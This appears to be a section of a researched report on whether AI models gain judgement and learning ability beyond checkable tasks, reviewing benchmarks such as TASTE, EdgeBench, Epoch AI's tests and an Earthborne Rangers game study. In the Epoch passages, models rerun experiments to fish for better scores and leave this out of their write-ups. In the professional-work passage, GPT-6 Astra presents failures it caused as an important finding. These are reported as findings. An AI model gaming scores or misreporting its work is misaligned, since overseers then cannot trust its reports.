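Models are improving on some work that no program can score, but the evidence is much weaker than for mathematics and code. Anthropic reports the fastest gains, but these are for its own models and were judged by another Claude model. Where human experts set the standard, models mostly still fall short of a competent professional. Testers have repeated few of these measurements often enough to show a trend.

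RLVR can't directly train a skill that no program can score. So if a model practises mainly on checkable problems and becomes a better judge of research directions, some of that improvement may have carried over from the practice. Such transfer would be especially valuable because it would improve models at the work for which companies find it hardest to build training environments. It would also affect how fast AI develops. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) identifies judgement in choosing goals as the gap between today's models and one that could design its own successor.

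### Grading without an answer key

OpenAI's GDPval uses blind comparisons by experts. Professionals see a model's report or spreadsheet and one that a person in their own occupation produced for the same assignment, and pick the better one without knowing which is which. The judges needn't agree on what perfect work looks like, but the result depends on how good the human's work was.

Judges can instead hold the work to a fixed standard. On the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from real freelance projects, judges decide whether a client would accept the finished product. Work that is almost usable counts as a failure, so a model can improve a lot before its score rises.

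Language models can also judge thousands of pieces of work at little cost. But a model judge may miss the same flaws as the model it grades, especially if the same company trained both.

The most demanding method uses unpublished research. Testers give the model a question that researchers have already spent months answering, and those researchers grade its attempt. The model can't have seen the answer in training and can't find it online. But each question takes experts months to produce and stops being useful once their paper is out.

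### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's engineers use Claude through Claude Code, a tool that lets a model read, write and run code. The company sorted their sessions by difficulty. On the most open-ended problems, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success if Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction.

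A judge that always scores too high would inflate the figures but wouldn't make them rise, so a rise this steep probably reflects real progress. But the sessions also changed. Engineers learn which problems they can safely hand over, and Anthropic acknowledges that shifts in workload can affect the figures in the short term.

A bigger problem is that a program could check some of the work Anthropic calls "open-ended." Anthropic uses the term for loosely specified problems, where the engineer can't say in advance what a solution would be. In its example, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Nobody could have said beforehand where the fault lay, but a program could check the fix by testing whether the jobs still crashed.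 If many of the sessions are like this, the 76 percent mostly measures skill at finding checkable answers to vague questions.

Anthropic's other test comes closer to measuring judgement. Its staff searched research sessions from January to March 2026 and picked 129 moments when a researcher took a step that sent the session off course for a while. They showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

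The comparison favored the models, as Anthropic points out, because the company deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If research consisted only of these two kinds of moment, and Mythos Preview's own win rate on the second kind were 20 percent, the first kind would have to make up about two thirds of all moments for that model to match the researchers.

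The comparison between models is more useful because they were all tested on the same 129 moments. The 13-point rise, about 17 moments, is a little over twice the standard error if the two results are independent, so chance is an unlikely but still plausible explanation. The judge could also have contributed if it favors suggestions that resemble its own, since a newer model could then win more often just by being more like the judge.

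### Can models recognise a good research proposal?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used human researchers to set the standard for a similar skill. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before these discussions, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some had misread a proposal. Others disagreed about how well a technique would work, or how to weigh importance against practicality. To make the standard more reliable, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers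 would make the same choice 77 percent of the time on the 92 pairs that remained. TASTE therefore consists of the clearer cases, and experts may not share a judgement on closer ones that a model could be expected to match.

The models did badly even on these. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and August 2026, with accuracy from about 41 to 60 percent. All but one had scores statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Newer models were not clearly better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they are among the leaders on general tests of multi-step work.

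The exception was Claude Fable 5, at 60 percent. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. If all 19 models were guessing independently, the chance that at least one would score this high would be more than a third. However, Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48 percent at the lowest effort to 60 at the highest. It improved by the same 12 points when it scored each proposal separately, which makes luck a less convincing explanation.

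When two proposals in TASTE addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69 percent of the 74 pairs that addressed different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question right. That is far worse than guessing, so the likely cause is a specific bias rather than random error. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. A future jump in TASTE scores could therefore come from correcting this one bias, without much improvement in research judgement.

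### Can agents do the research themselves?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the whole research process using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a model no longer resembles the data it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for model use and access to rented chips for experiments. It had to write its own paper, which one or more of the original authors then graded.

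The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, debugged rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. But the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents went wrong when deciding what to do next. Both began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human researchers' own, but dropped them after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. In the personas project, the agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals, found that they didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed. The grader Viet Nguyen called that conclusion "a huge leap".

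The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less open to another approach. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) add in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI. Still, neither paper was a borderline case, and nearly all the same failures recurred when the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's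 own agent software.

The bigger limitation for early warning is that the study covers only one point in time. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models, but each round will need new questions, so scores could rise because the questions are easier.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more objective test by Epoch AI. Its researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training method and asked each to invent a better one, with 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. It came from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. A program can measure how much a new method improves training, but it can't determine which idea is worth a week's work, so the models had to decide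 that themselves.

Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. A more generous assessment would put Sol at 35 percent, but its method also slowed training considerably. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up, and a tester who relied on the two models' reports would have recorded both attempts as successes.

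Poor ideas explain only part of these results. The human technique was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but neither matched its results. Fable 5.1 began to implement it and gave up after several bad experiments. Models evidently still have difficulty carrying out a good idea and knowing when to persist with one.

Models also have trouble with short tasks that depend on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports new test results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

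### Professional work

Most work that can't be scored automatically is more routine than research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on jobs Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and held them to the standards employees have to meet. In October 2026, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the test had 11 tasks, so one or two of them could move the average noticeably.

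Hong and colleagues write that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, so a score of 65 percent doesn't mean that Epoch could use 65 percent of it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' responses so tightly that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do.

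*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November. None of the six met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of general capability.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index started far lower. In its first results, from October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of 240 freelance projects. That figure is too old to describe current models, but it illustrates how much the scoring rule matters. Epoch gives partial credit, while the index counts only acceptable projects. Under the index's rule, the October models would have scored close to zero on Epoch's tasks as well. An all-or-nothing score can stay near zero for years and then climb quickly once nearly acceptable work becomes acceptable. Partial-credit scores rise earlier, but some of the gain may come from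 meeting the easiest requirements.

Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch has partly automated that job and dropped it from the test. Dropping solved tasks keeps the test difficult, but it also holds down the average score. Real progress could then look like a plateau unless people tracking the score over time keep the old tasks in a separate series.

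### One rising curve, or a widening gap?

Researchers disagree more about where scores are heading than about today's scores. Anthropic writes that every capability it can measure, including harder-to-define ones, has followed the same curve, and that the curve has not yet bent. It suggests that models may learn research taste as they learned to explain why a joke is funny, after failing at it for a time. The philosopher Toby Ord predicted in June 2026 that performance on unverifiable tasks would plateau at a lower level. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

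The chasm can widen even while models steadily improve on work that can't be checked automatically. If a model's coding score rises from 40 to 90 while its research judgement score rises from 20 to 35, both have improved, but the gap has grown from 20 points to 55. Ord's prediction, however, requires the judgement score to level off. Testing it would require giving several generations of models the same unverifiable task, with the same judges. Anthropic's next-step test comes closest to this, and its scores were still rising at the most recent result.

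Anthropic can only report on capabilities it can measure, and the easiest to measure are those with checkable results. For example, it asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. On a safety research problem with a numerical score, Claude agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the starting level and the ceiling, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. Yet on TASTE, where the work has no such score, Anthropic's best model barely beat guessing. The tests and scales differ, but the results look more like a gap between the two kinds of work than a single trend across both.

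Data from inside other companies may point the same way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with OpenAI's and Google's figures for how long a task, in human working time, their models can complete in real research work. Naam finds that, at an 80 percent success rate, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because he has to convert one benchmark score into another to calculate them. Real work also differs from benchmarks in ways unrelated to verifiability, such as missing context and messy files.

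How much a gap would slow down AI research depends on how much of the work is judgement. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which models already do well. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that improvement on verifiable tasks alone would lead to explosive progress. Both sides invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

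1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 80 percent of the work 100 times faster and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job gets only 4.8 times faster. If people do only 5 percent, it gets about 17 times faster. Anthropic suggests that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, but nobody has measured that share well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up research at the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

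### When companies train on judgement directly

Unverifiable work is a good sign of transfer only if the developer hasn't trained on it, and developers now have ways to do so. Baig and colleagues mention one that Gunjal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Someone writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A judge model checks each attempt against the list, and the training program combines the results. In a simple version, the reward is

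*R* = Σ *w*i*c*i / Σ *w*i

Here *c*i is 1 if the attempt meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*i is that criterion's weight. For example, a rubric for research proposals might have three criteria: the proposal names a result that would prove it wrong (weight 3), discusses the closest earlier work (weight 2) and fits the budget (weight 1). A proposal that meets only the first and last scores 4/6, or about 0.67. Training then makes attempts with above-average scores more likely, as it does for code.

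A learned reward model, like the one Yin and colleagues used for their chat training, serves the same purpose without a written list.

Because of these methods, a gain in judgement may come from training on similar tasks. When Claude gets better at choosing the next step in an investigation, the skill may have carried over from training on code, or Anthropic may have trained it on research decisions, for which its own staff's sessions would be an obvious source of examples. The published results fit either explanation.

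A reliable judge of research would make direct training much more powerful. Kirgis and colleagues note that the AI reviewers in their study seemed better at criticising research than the agents were at producing it, and that RL could exploit this difference. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so nobody knows whether those reviewers can recognise a good one. A reviewer that rejects everything would be useless for training because it would give every attempt the same score.

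Training against a judge can also raise scores without improving the work. A model learns whatever the judge rewards, which may include a confident tone or a reassuring list of limitations. If testers then use a similar judge, they will record a gain that a human expert wouldn't see. Human graders who had no part in the training are a better check.

Even if the gains came entirely from rubrics, they would matter, because companies could improve their models' judgement one field at a time by paying people to write rubrics. The hiring and rubric-writing would give outsiders some warning.

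### Measuring the spillover

A simple way to express how far training on checkable tasks improves other work is to divide one gain by the other:

spillover = gain on unverifiable tasks / gain on verifiable tasks

A spillover of 0.1 means a 20-point improvement on verifiable tasks came with a 2-point improvement on unverifiable ones. The formula resembles the transfer ratio, but the transfer ratio's numerator measures improvement on untrained tasks, and unverifiable tasks aren't necessarily untrained. If a developer trains a model on mathematics graded by a program and on essays graded with a rubric, spillover could be close to 1 without any transfer. The measure is informative only if the tester leaves out every unverifiable task the developer trained on, by whatever method.

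The two gains also need a common scale, because a point on a coding test isn't worth the same as a point on TASTE. One option is to measure how much of the distance to human experts each gain covers. Suppose a model's coding score rises from 40 to 80, where experts score 90, which covers 80 percent of the distance. Its TASTE score rises from 55 to 60, where experts score 77, which covers about 23 percent. Spillover is then 0.23/0.80, or about 0.28. But Baig and colleagues have a second estimate of human agreement, 83 percent, from the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. With that figure, spillover falls to about 0.22, so uncertainty about the human baseline alone changes the result by about a fifth.

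Testers could instead compare amounts of practice. Suppose training one copy of a model on 10,000 mathematics problems improves its ability to judge the clarity of a proof as much as training another copy on 2,000 direct examples of such judgements. The ratio is then five mathematics problems to one direct example. Both copies take the same test, so the comparison does not mix scales. However, training the second copy requires a rubric or reward model that is good enough to learn from.

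Calculating spillover properly requires versions of one model from just before and just after RL, and a full list of the training tasks. Without that list, outsiders can't tell which tasks belong in the denominator and may include verifiable tests that the developer never trained for. That would usually make the verifiable gain look smaller, and the spillover larger, than it was.

Finally, the measurement needs many more expert judgements than current tests contain. To measure a 5-point gain on a test like TASTE to within 5 points, a tester would need about 740 pairs, or fewer if the two versions of the model tend to make the same mistakes. TASTE's scoring and discussion sessions took about 90 hours of researchers' time for 92 usable pairs. At that rate, 740 pairs would take about 720 hours and cost less than $150,000, even at $200 an hour. A leading developer could easily afford this, since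 it spends far more on training environments.

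## Does each new task take less data and practice to learn?

If practice on many tasks gives a model general skills, the model should need less data and practice to learn each new task. A steady decline would be a useful early sign because it could appear while the model was still weak at most things. Newer models seem to learn faster within a session, and in autumn 2026 the best of them began to improve with practice at a board game that earlier models had failed to learn. Much less is publicly known about how much training a new domain takes, which would be the most direct evidence of whether RL gains spread.

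### Three costs of a new skill

Suppose a developer wants a model to prepare tax returns. Training the skill into the model's weights might take 2,000 practice returns, and someone must first build those returns, a copy of the tax software and a grader. A model without that training might still learn much of the skill in one session, for example from an accountant's corrections to its first ten returns. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

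The price of an environment, the amount of training data a model needs, and the amount of practice it needs within a session can change separately, though people often treat them as one. If AI gets better at writing graders, environments become cheaper even if a model needs just as many of them. A model that learns from ten corrections loses what it learned when the session ends, so its successor may still need the 2,000 returns. Of the three, only training data and session practice measure sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill.

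### What earlier training saves

Danny Hernandez and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed a way to measure savings in training data in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They trained some models on Python code from scratch and others after pretraining on English text. "Effective data transferred" is the extra Python that a model starting from scratch would need to match a pretrained one. If a pretrained model reaches a certain accuracy with 1 million lines of Python and a fresh model needs 10 million, pretraining was worth 9 million lines. Their results fitted the formula

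DT = *k* × (DF)^α × *N*^β

Here DT is the effective data transferred from pretraining, DF is the amount of Python used in training, *N* is the number of weights and *k* is a constant. With α at about 0.18 and β at about 0.38, making the model ten times as large multiplied the effective data transferred by about 2.4. Using ten times as much Python multiplied it by only 1.5, so pretraining mattered most when Python was scarce.

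In *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, Biao Zhang and colleagues (2024) fitted similar curves for translation and summarisation. Enlarging the model helped more than adding pretraining data. Neither team studied RL, where the data are tasks and attempts.

A developer could use the same idea to measure how much RL on mathematics and code helps with other work. The developer would train two copies of a model on contract drafting, one saved just before the RL stage and one just after. If the earlier copy needed 2,000 tasks to reach a set score and the later one needed 500, the RL stage would have reduced the training needed by 1,500 contract tasks.

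Comparisons with people are harder to interpret because how efficient a learner looks depends on how much of its earlier experience is counted. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies train self-driving systems on billions of miles. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap 1*, the researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that the two are not directly comparable, because the teenager also has years of life experience.

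### Twelve hours on one task

Most of the recent measurements concern practice within a session. The largest is *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance Seed, the AI research arm of the Chinese company that created TikTok. It recorded about 38,000 hours of work by AI agents on 134 tasks. The tasks cover science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal proofs and games, and take human experts 57 hours on average.

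An agent has its own workspace, where it can run tests and see errors. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which applies hidden tests or a rubric and sends back a score or a diagnosis. Five models had three 12-hour runs at each task. The researchers recorded each run's best score so far and averaged the results over all the tasks. The averages closely followed the curve

S(*t*) = Smax / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)^β)

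S(*t*) is the score after *t* hours, Smax is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and *t*mid is the time at which the score reaches half that ceiling. A larger β squeezes progress into a shorter stretch of time. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the formula for data transferred.)

A model with a ceiling of 60, a β of 1 and a midpoint of 4 hours would score 60 / (1 + 4/2), or 20, after 2 hours. A newer model with the same ceiling and β but a midpoint of 2 hours would score 60 / (1 + 2/2), or 30. The newer model's advantage shrinks as both approach the ceiling. After 12 hours, the older model would score 45 and the newer one about 51.

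A curve fitted to just the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining scores with a typical error of less than one point. Single runs are much less regular. In one where GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves, only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, and most of the improvement came in a few jumps.

Zhu and colleagues explain the curve by treating a task as a network of small achievements. Those that an agent has already unlocked help it reach their neighbours. If *x* is the share of the attainable score unlocked so far, then

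d*x* / d(log *t*) = β*x*(1 − *x*)

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to learn. The curve uses the logarithm of time because the researchers assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the number of possibilities to search. This explanation is plausible, but the close fit is very weak evidence for it, because three other S-shaped curves based on different mathematics fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points against 0.39.

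After 12 hours, the five models' scores ranged from 14 to 55 in formal mathematics but only from 37 to 47 in professional work, a difference the average doesn't show. Whatever put the leading models ahead seems to have helped them much less in professional work, which is graded with rubrics. But the range may also be narrower because rubrics separate good work from bad less sharply than a proof checker does.

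### Is learning speed really doubling?

Zhu and colleagues report that the learning speed of the best agents has been doubling about every three months. They chose 18 tasks on which different models' first attempts scored about the same, around 7 points out of 100, and measured how many points each model gained on average in two hours. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained about eight times as many points as GPT-5-Codex had in September 2025.

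However, a model can gain more in two hours without learning faster. In the example above, a model with the same 4-hour midpoint but a ceiling of 90 would also score 30 after two hours. A model can also gain more in that time simply by running faster. The better evidence is that later models improved on their previous best with a larger share of their submissions, so they probably did get more out of each attempt.

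Choosing tasks where first attempts score similarly removes only some of the effect of prior knowledge. A model that has practised thousands of optimisation problems might start with a crude solution worth 7 points, then look like a fast learner as it applies techniques it already knew, one by one. Scores also cannot exceed 100, so a model that starts at 7 can gain at most 93 points, and measured learning speed must eventually stop doubling however well models learn.

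A program's best score can rise through repeated attempts even if it learns nothing. If each independent attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65 percent. To measure how much experience helps, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. It averaged 43.0 in one continuous run, and 36.1 when they split the time into six two-hour runs, each starting from nothing, and kept the best result.

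Experience therefore added about 7 points, though not all of that is learning, because an agent that starts again has to rebuild files that the continuous run keeps. The comparison also covers only one model, so it can't show whether the benefit of experience has grown from one generation to the next, as an early signal would have to. Repeating it with GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5 would have given better evidence about learning than the doubling figure does.

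### A game that models could not learn

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), also from July, describes a test in which experience made almost no difference. In Earthborne Rangers, a player builds a deck of 24 cards and explores a wilderness to complete objectives, 21 of which count in the test. The game is obscure, so models probably hadn't learned it in pretraining. It also needs little visual skill, which rules out one common cause of failure. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the section used in the test.

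Agents could play 10 or 30 games and keep notes, knowing that only the last fifth would count. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no improvement over 30 games and stayed far below an experienced player who had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. Newer models beat those of a year earlier only because they started from higher scores.

Epoch AI traces the failure to two habits. The first was losing too many cards to "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck until the deck is empty and the day ends. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round and expert play about 0.6. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, which gave them about half as many rounds in a day as the expert. The second was trying few kinds of deck, although they had dozens of games in which to experiment without penalty. Some older models had explored four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

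Giving models a strategy guide from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, partly because of shortcomings in the guide. A more detailed guide that Epoch AI wrote later, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, had a larger effect. The first result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that models can't use good advice.

### What changed by December

The original human baseline was one player's account of one good run. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better baseline. In July and August, 15 people with varying experience of the game each began up to ten playthroughs, with nearly the same information and interface as the agents. Two people dropped out early. The best player achieved all 21 objectives.

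Epoch AI also began to measure learning separately from starting skill. It gives a model ten playthroughs of a game and takes the better of the last two scores. It then runs the model again with only two playthroughs and tells it to score as high as possible immediately. The difference between the two runs' results is the model's learning score. A model that already knows the game well does well in both runs, so its learning score is low.

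In July, learning scores were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The comparison with people needs some care because Epoch AI's earlier analysis measured human learning from players' first two games, which the players knew wouldn't count. If players explored in those games instead of trying to score, their later improvement would look larger than it was.

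Scores on the test jumped before models got better at learning. According to the page on Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it let players bypass much of the planning that the test was meant to measure. Other leading models scored about the same without the card, so their results are probably still comparable with earlier ones.

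The recent rise in learning scores is among the better signs that models are gaining a general ability. If developers had just trained on this game or similar ones, scores after two playthroughs should have risen too, leaving less to gain from practice. But the evidence comes from a single game, and an outside auditor, Generality Labs, warned that the test's note-taking setup held models back. Some of the rise may therefore reflect better handling of notes, which Epoch AI counts as part of the skill.

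### Why practice helped in one test and not the other

Zhu et al. and Epoch AI both included GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in their tests, but one team found steady improvement and the other found none. Both results can be right, because it is easier to improve a piece of work than to get better at a skill.

An EdgeBench agent keeps its best solution, so the bugs it has fixed stay fixed and it can discard a failed experiment without lowering its score. In Earthborne Rangers, each game starts afresh, and an agent keeps only what it has written down or carried over in a summary. It has to draw advice from a long, partly random game and then follow that advice in new circumstances.

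EdgeBench also gives agents more specific feedback than the board game does. Its judge often identifies which part of an agent's work is weak. In the gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 used component scores to find one badly wrong quantity, and fixing it produced the biggest improvement of the run. In the board game, an agent has to discover the objectives itself and then work out which of hundreds of moves made it lose. Many EdgeBench tasks also resemble the code and optimisation problems that companies train their models on.

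In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), models had an hour to write a program that plays the video game StarCraft. The number of practice games against the strongest opponents was the best predictor of the final score, though a stronger model may simply organise more practice. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of the levels in a set of unfamiliar games.

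For early warning, improvement across separate attempts matters more than progress on one saved file. An agent that has improved one client's spreadsheet may not carry what it learned to the next client the way an employee who has gotten better at the job does.

### Learning from one task to the next

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) isolates this kind of learning with very simple games. In one, the player must find a hidden number between 1 and 1,000, and learns after each guess whether the answer is higher or lower. Halving the range each time takes up to ten guesses. But over a series of ten rounds, the answer is always 592, 781 or 926, so an attentive player would notice and start guessing those three.

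Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still halving the range in the ninth round, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly. In a related game, Gemini wrote that all the earlier answers had been well below the upper limit, but still opened with the midpoint. These models are old, but the experiment shows that noticing a pattern and acting on it are separate skills. Giving a model a full description of the pattern sometimes made it play worse, because it broke the rules of the game to follow the pattern.

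The team then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in two ways. Ordinary RL rewarded it for single rounds. The other method, which Mittal and colleagues call cross-task RL, rewarded it for its total over a whole series, so finding the pattern early led to more reward later. In the number game, the untrained model averaged 0.18 in the last round, the model with ordinary RL 0.31 and the one with cross-task RL 0.63. Ordinary RL improved the model's play but didn't make it better at learning over a series, and in five of the six games tested, that model did worse in the last round than in the first.

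To see which part of learning had improved, the team had one model play the early rounds of the number game and another take over with the full record. More of the benefit came from using the record well than from gathering better evidence.

Some of the gain carried over to games outside the training. A model trained on three games beat the untrained model on the fourth by 14 percent on average. The size of this effect is clearer beside the gain from training on all four:

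| Game left out | Untrained model | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four | Share of the direct gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 | 12% |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 | 25% |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 | 13% |
| Secretary (choosing a candidate) | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 | 2% |

The scores are total rewards over ten rounds, and the last column divides the gain without direct training by the gain with it. Even the 25 percent may not all be learning, since the model could have become a better player in general. The model that hadn't trained on the number game still did slightly worse at it in the last round than in the first.

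So developers can train a model to learn from experience, but in this small experiment most of the benefit was limited to the games it had practised. The Earthborne Rangers results could therefore mean either that learning ability emerged from ordinary RL or that companies have begun to reward improvement over long series of tasks. In both cases the models can now learn something unfamiliar, but in the second case outsiders can infer less from the improvement about what mathematics and code training does by itself.

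### Practice that can be repeated a million times

A rival view holds that progress follows practice wherever companies can repeat it cheaply, and slows wherever they can't. Toby Ord set out the numbers behind it in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Late in pretraining, each token gives a model about 3 bits of new information. In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, a whole attempt gives at most 1 bit. The exact amount depends on the pass rate *p*:

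*H* = −*p* log2 *p* − (1 − *p*) log2(1 − *p*)

A pass-or-fail result provides 1 bit of information only when passing and failing are equally likely. In the calendar task, where 4 of 64 attempts pass, each result provides about 0.34 bits, or 22 bits for the batch. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the model writes 640,000 tokens to get those 22 bits. The same number of tokens in pretraining would provide about 1.9 million bits, nearly 90,000 times as much. Ord estimates the gap at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, and it widens as tasks get longer.

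He concludes that RL can make a model extremely good at what it practises but won't give it the breadth that pretraining did. He cites DeepMind's game-playing agents as a precedent, because training them on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another.

As Ord acknowledges, his arithmetic limits how much information a model can learn from each token, not how useful that information is. Much web text is nearly worthless to a model's users, whereas 22 bits that lead a model to check its work could help in every field. The small experiments that raised mathematics scores with 1,000 chat prompts suggest that a little information can bring out a lot of existing ability. Ord's figures explain why training a skill that the model lacks takes so many attempts, but they can't establish how much that training improves other skills.

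On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked why models had made such slow progress at using ordinary software through a screen, although a program can easily check whether an order went through. His answer was that these tasks lack "grindability". A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a code project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising at its checkout, and replicas of such sites take a lot of labour to build. Patel concedes that progress is also slow because models see little high-quality visual data in pretraining and an hour of video fills about a million tokens of context.

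Computer use has since improved. Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models, quotes an OpenAI figure of 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. This fits Patel's view, since he expected fast progress once models could write convincing copies of software themselves. Equally fast progress on tasks nobody can copy would be evidence against it. His examples of such tasks include winning court cases, building a company and running an election campaign, where the result may take months and nobody can replay the attempt with one decision changed.

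Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, extends the argument to office work. Engineers can train a robot to walk in simulation, because a floor doesn't react. Hammering is much harder to simulate, since small errors in the forces between hand and hammer can teach the robot a technique that fails with a real one. Robotics engineers call this the sim-to-real gap. Lee sees almost no such gap in Go, code or formal mathematics, where the practice environment follows the same rules as the real task. But most professional work involves other people, whose behaviour nobody can simulate well. He therefore doubts that AI will disrupt most professions in 2027 or 2028, though many people expect it to.

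If Patel and Lee are right, each new domain outside code and mathematics should still require a lot of data, and the cost of environments should rise as developers move to harder fields. But their argument is about training, so it is weaker if a model can learn from a handful of real cases after training ends.

### A robot that learns from one demonstration

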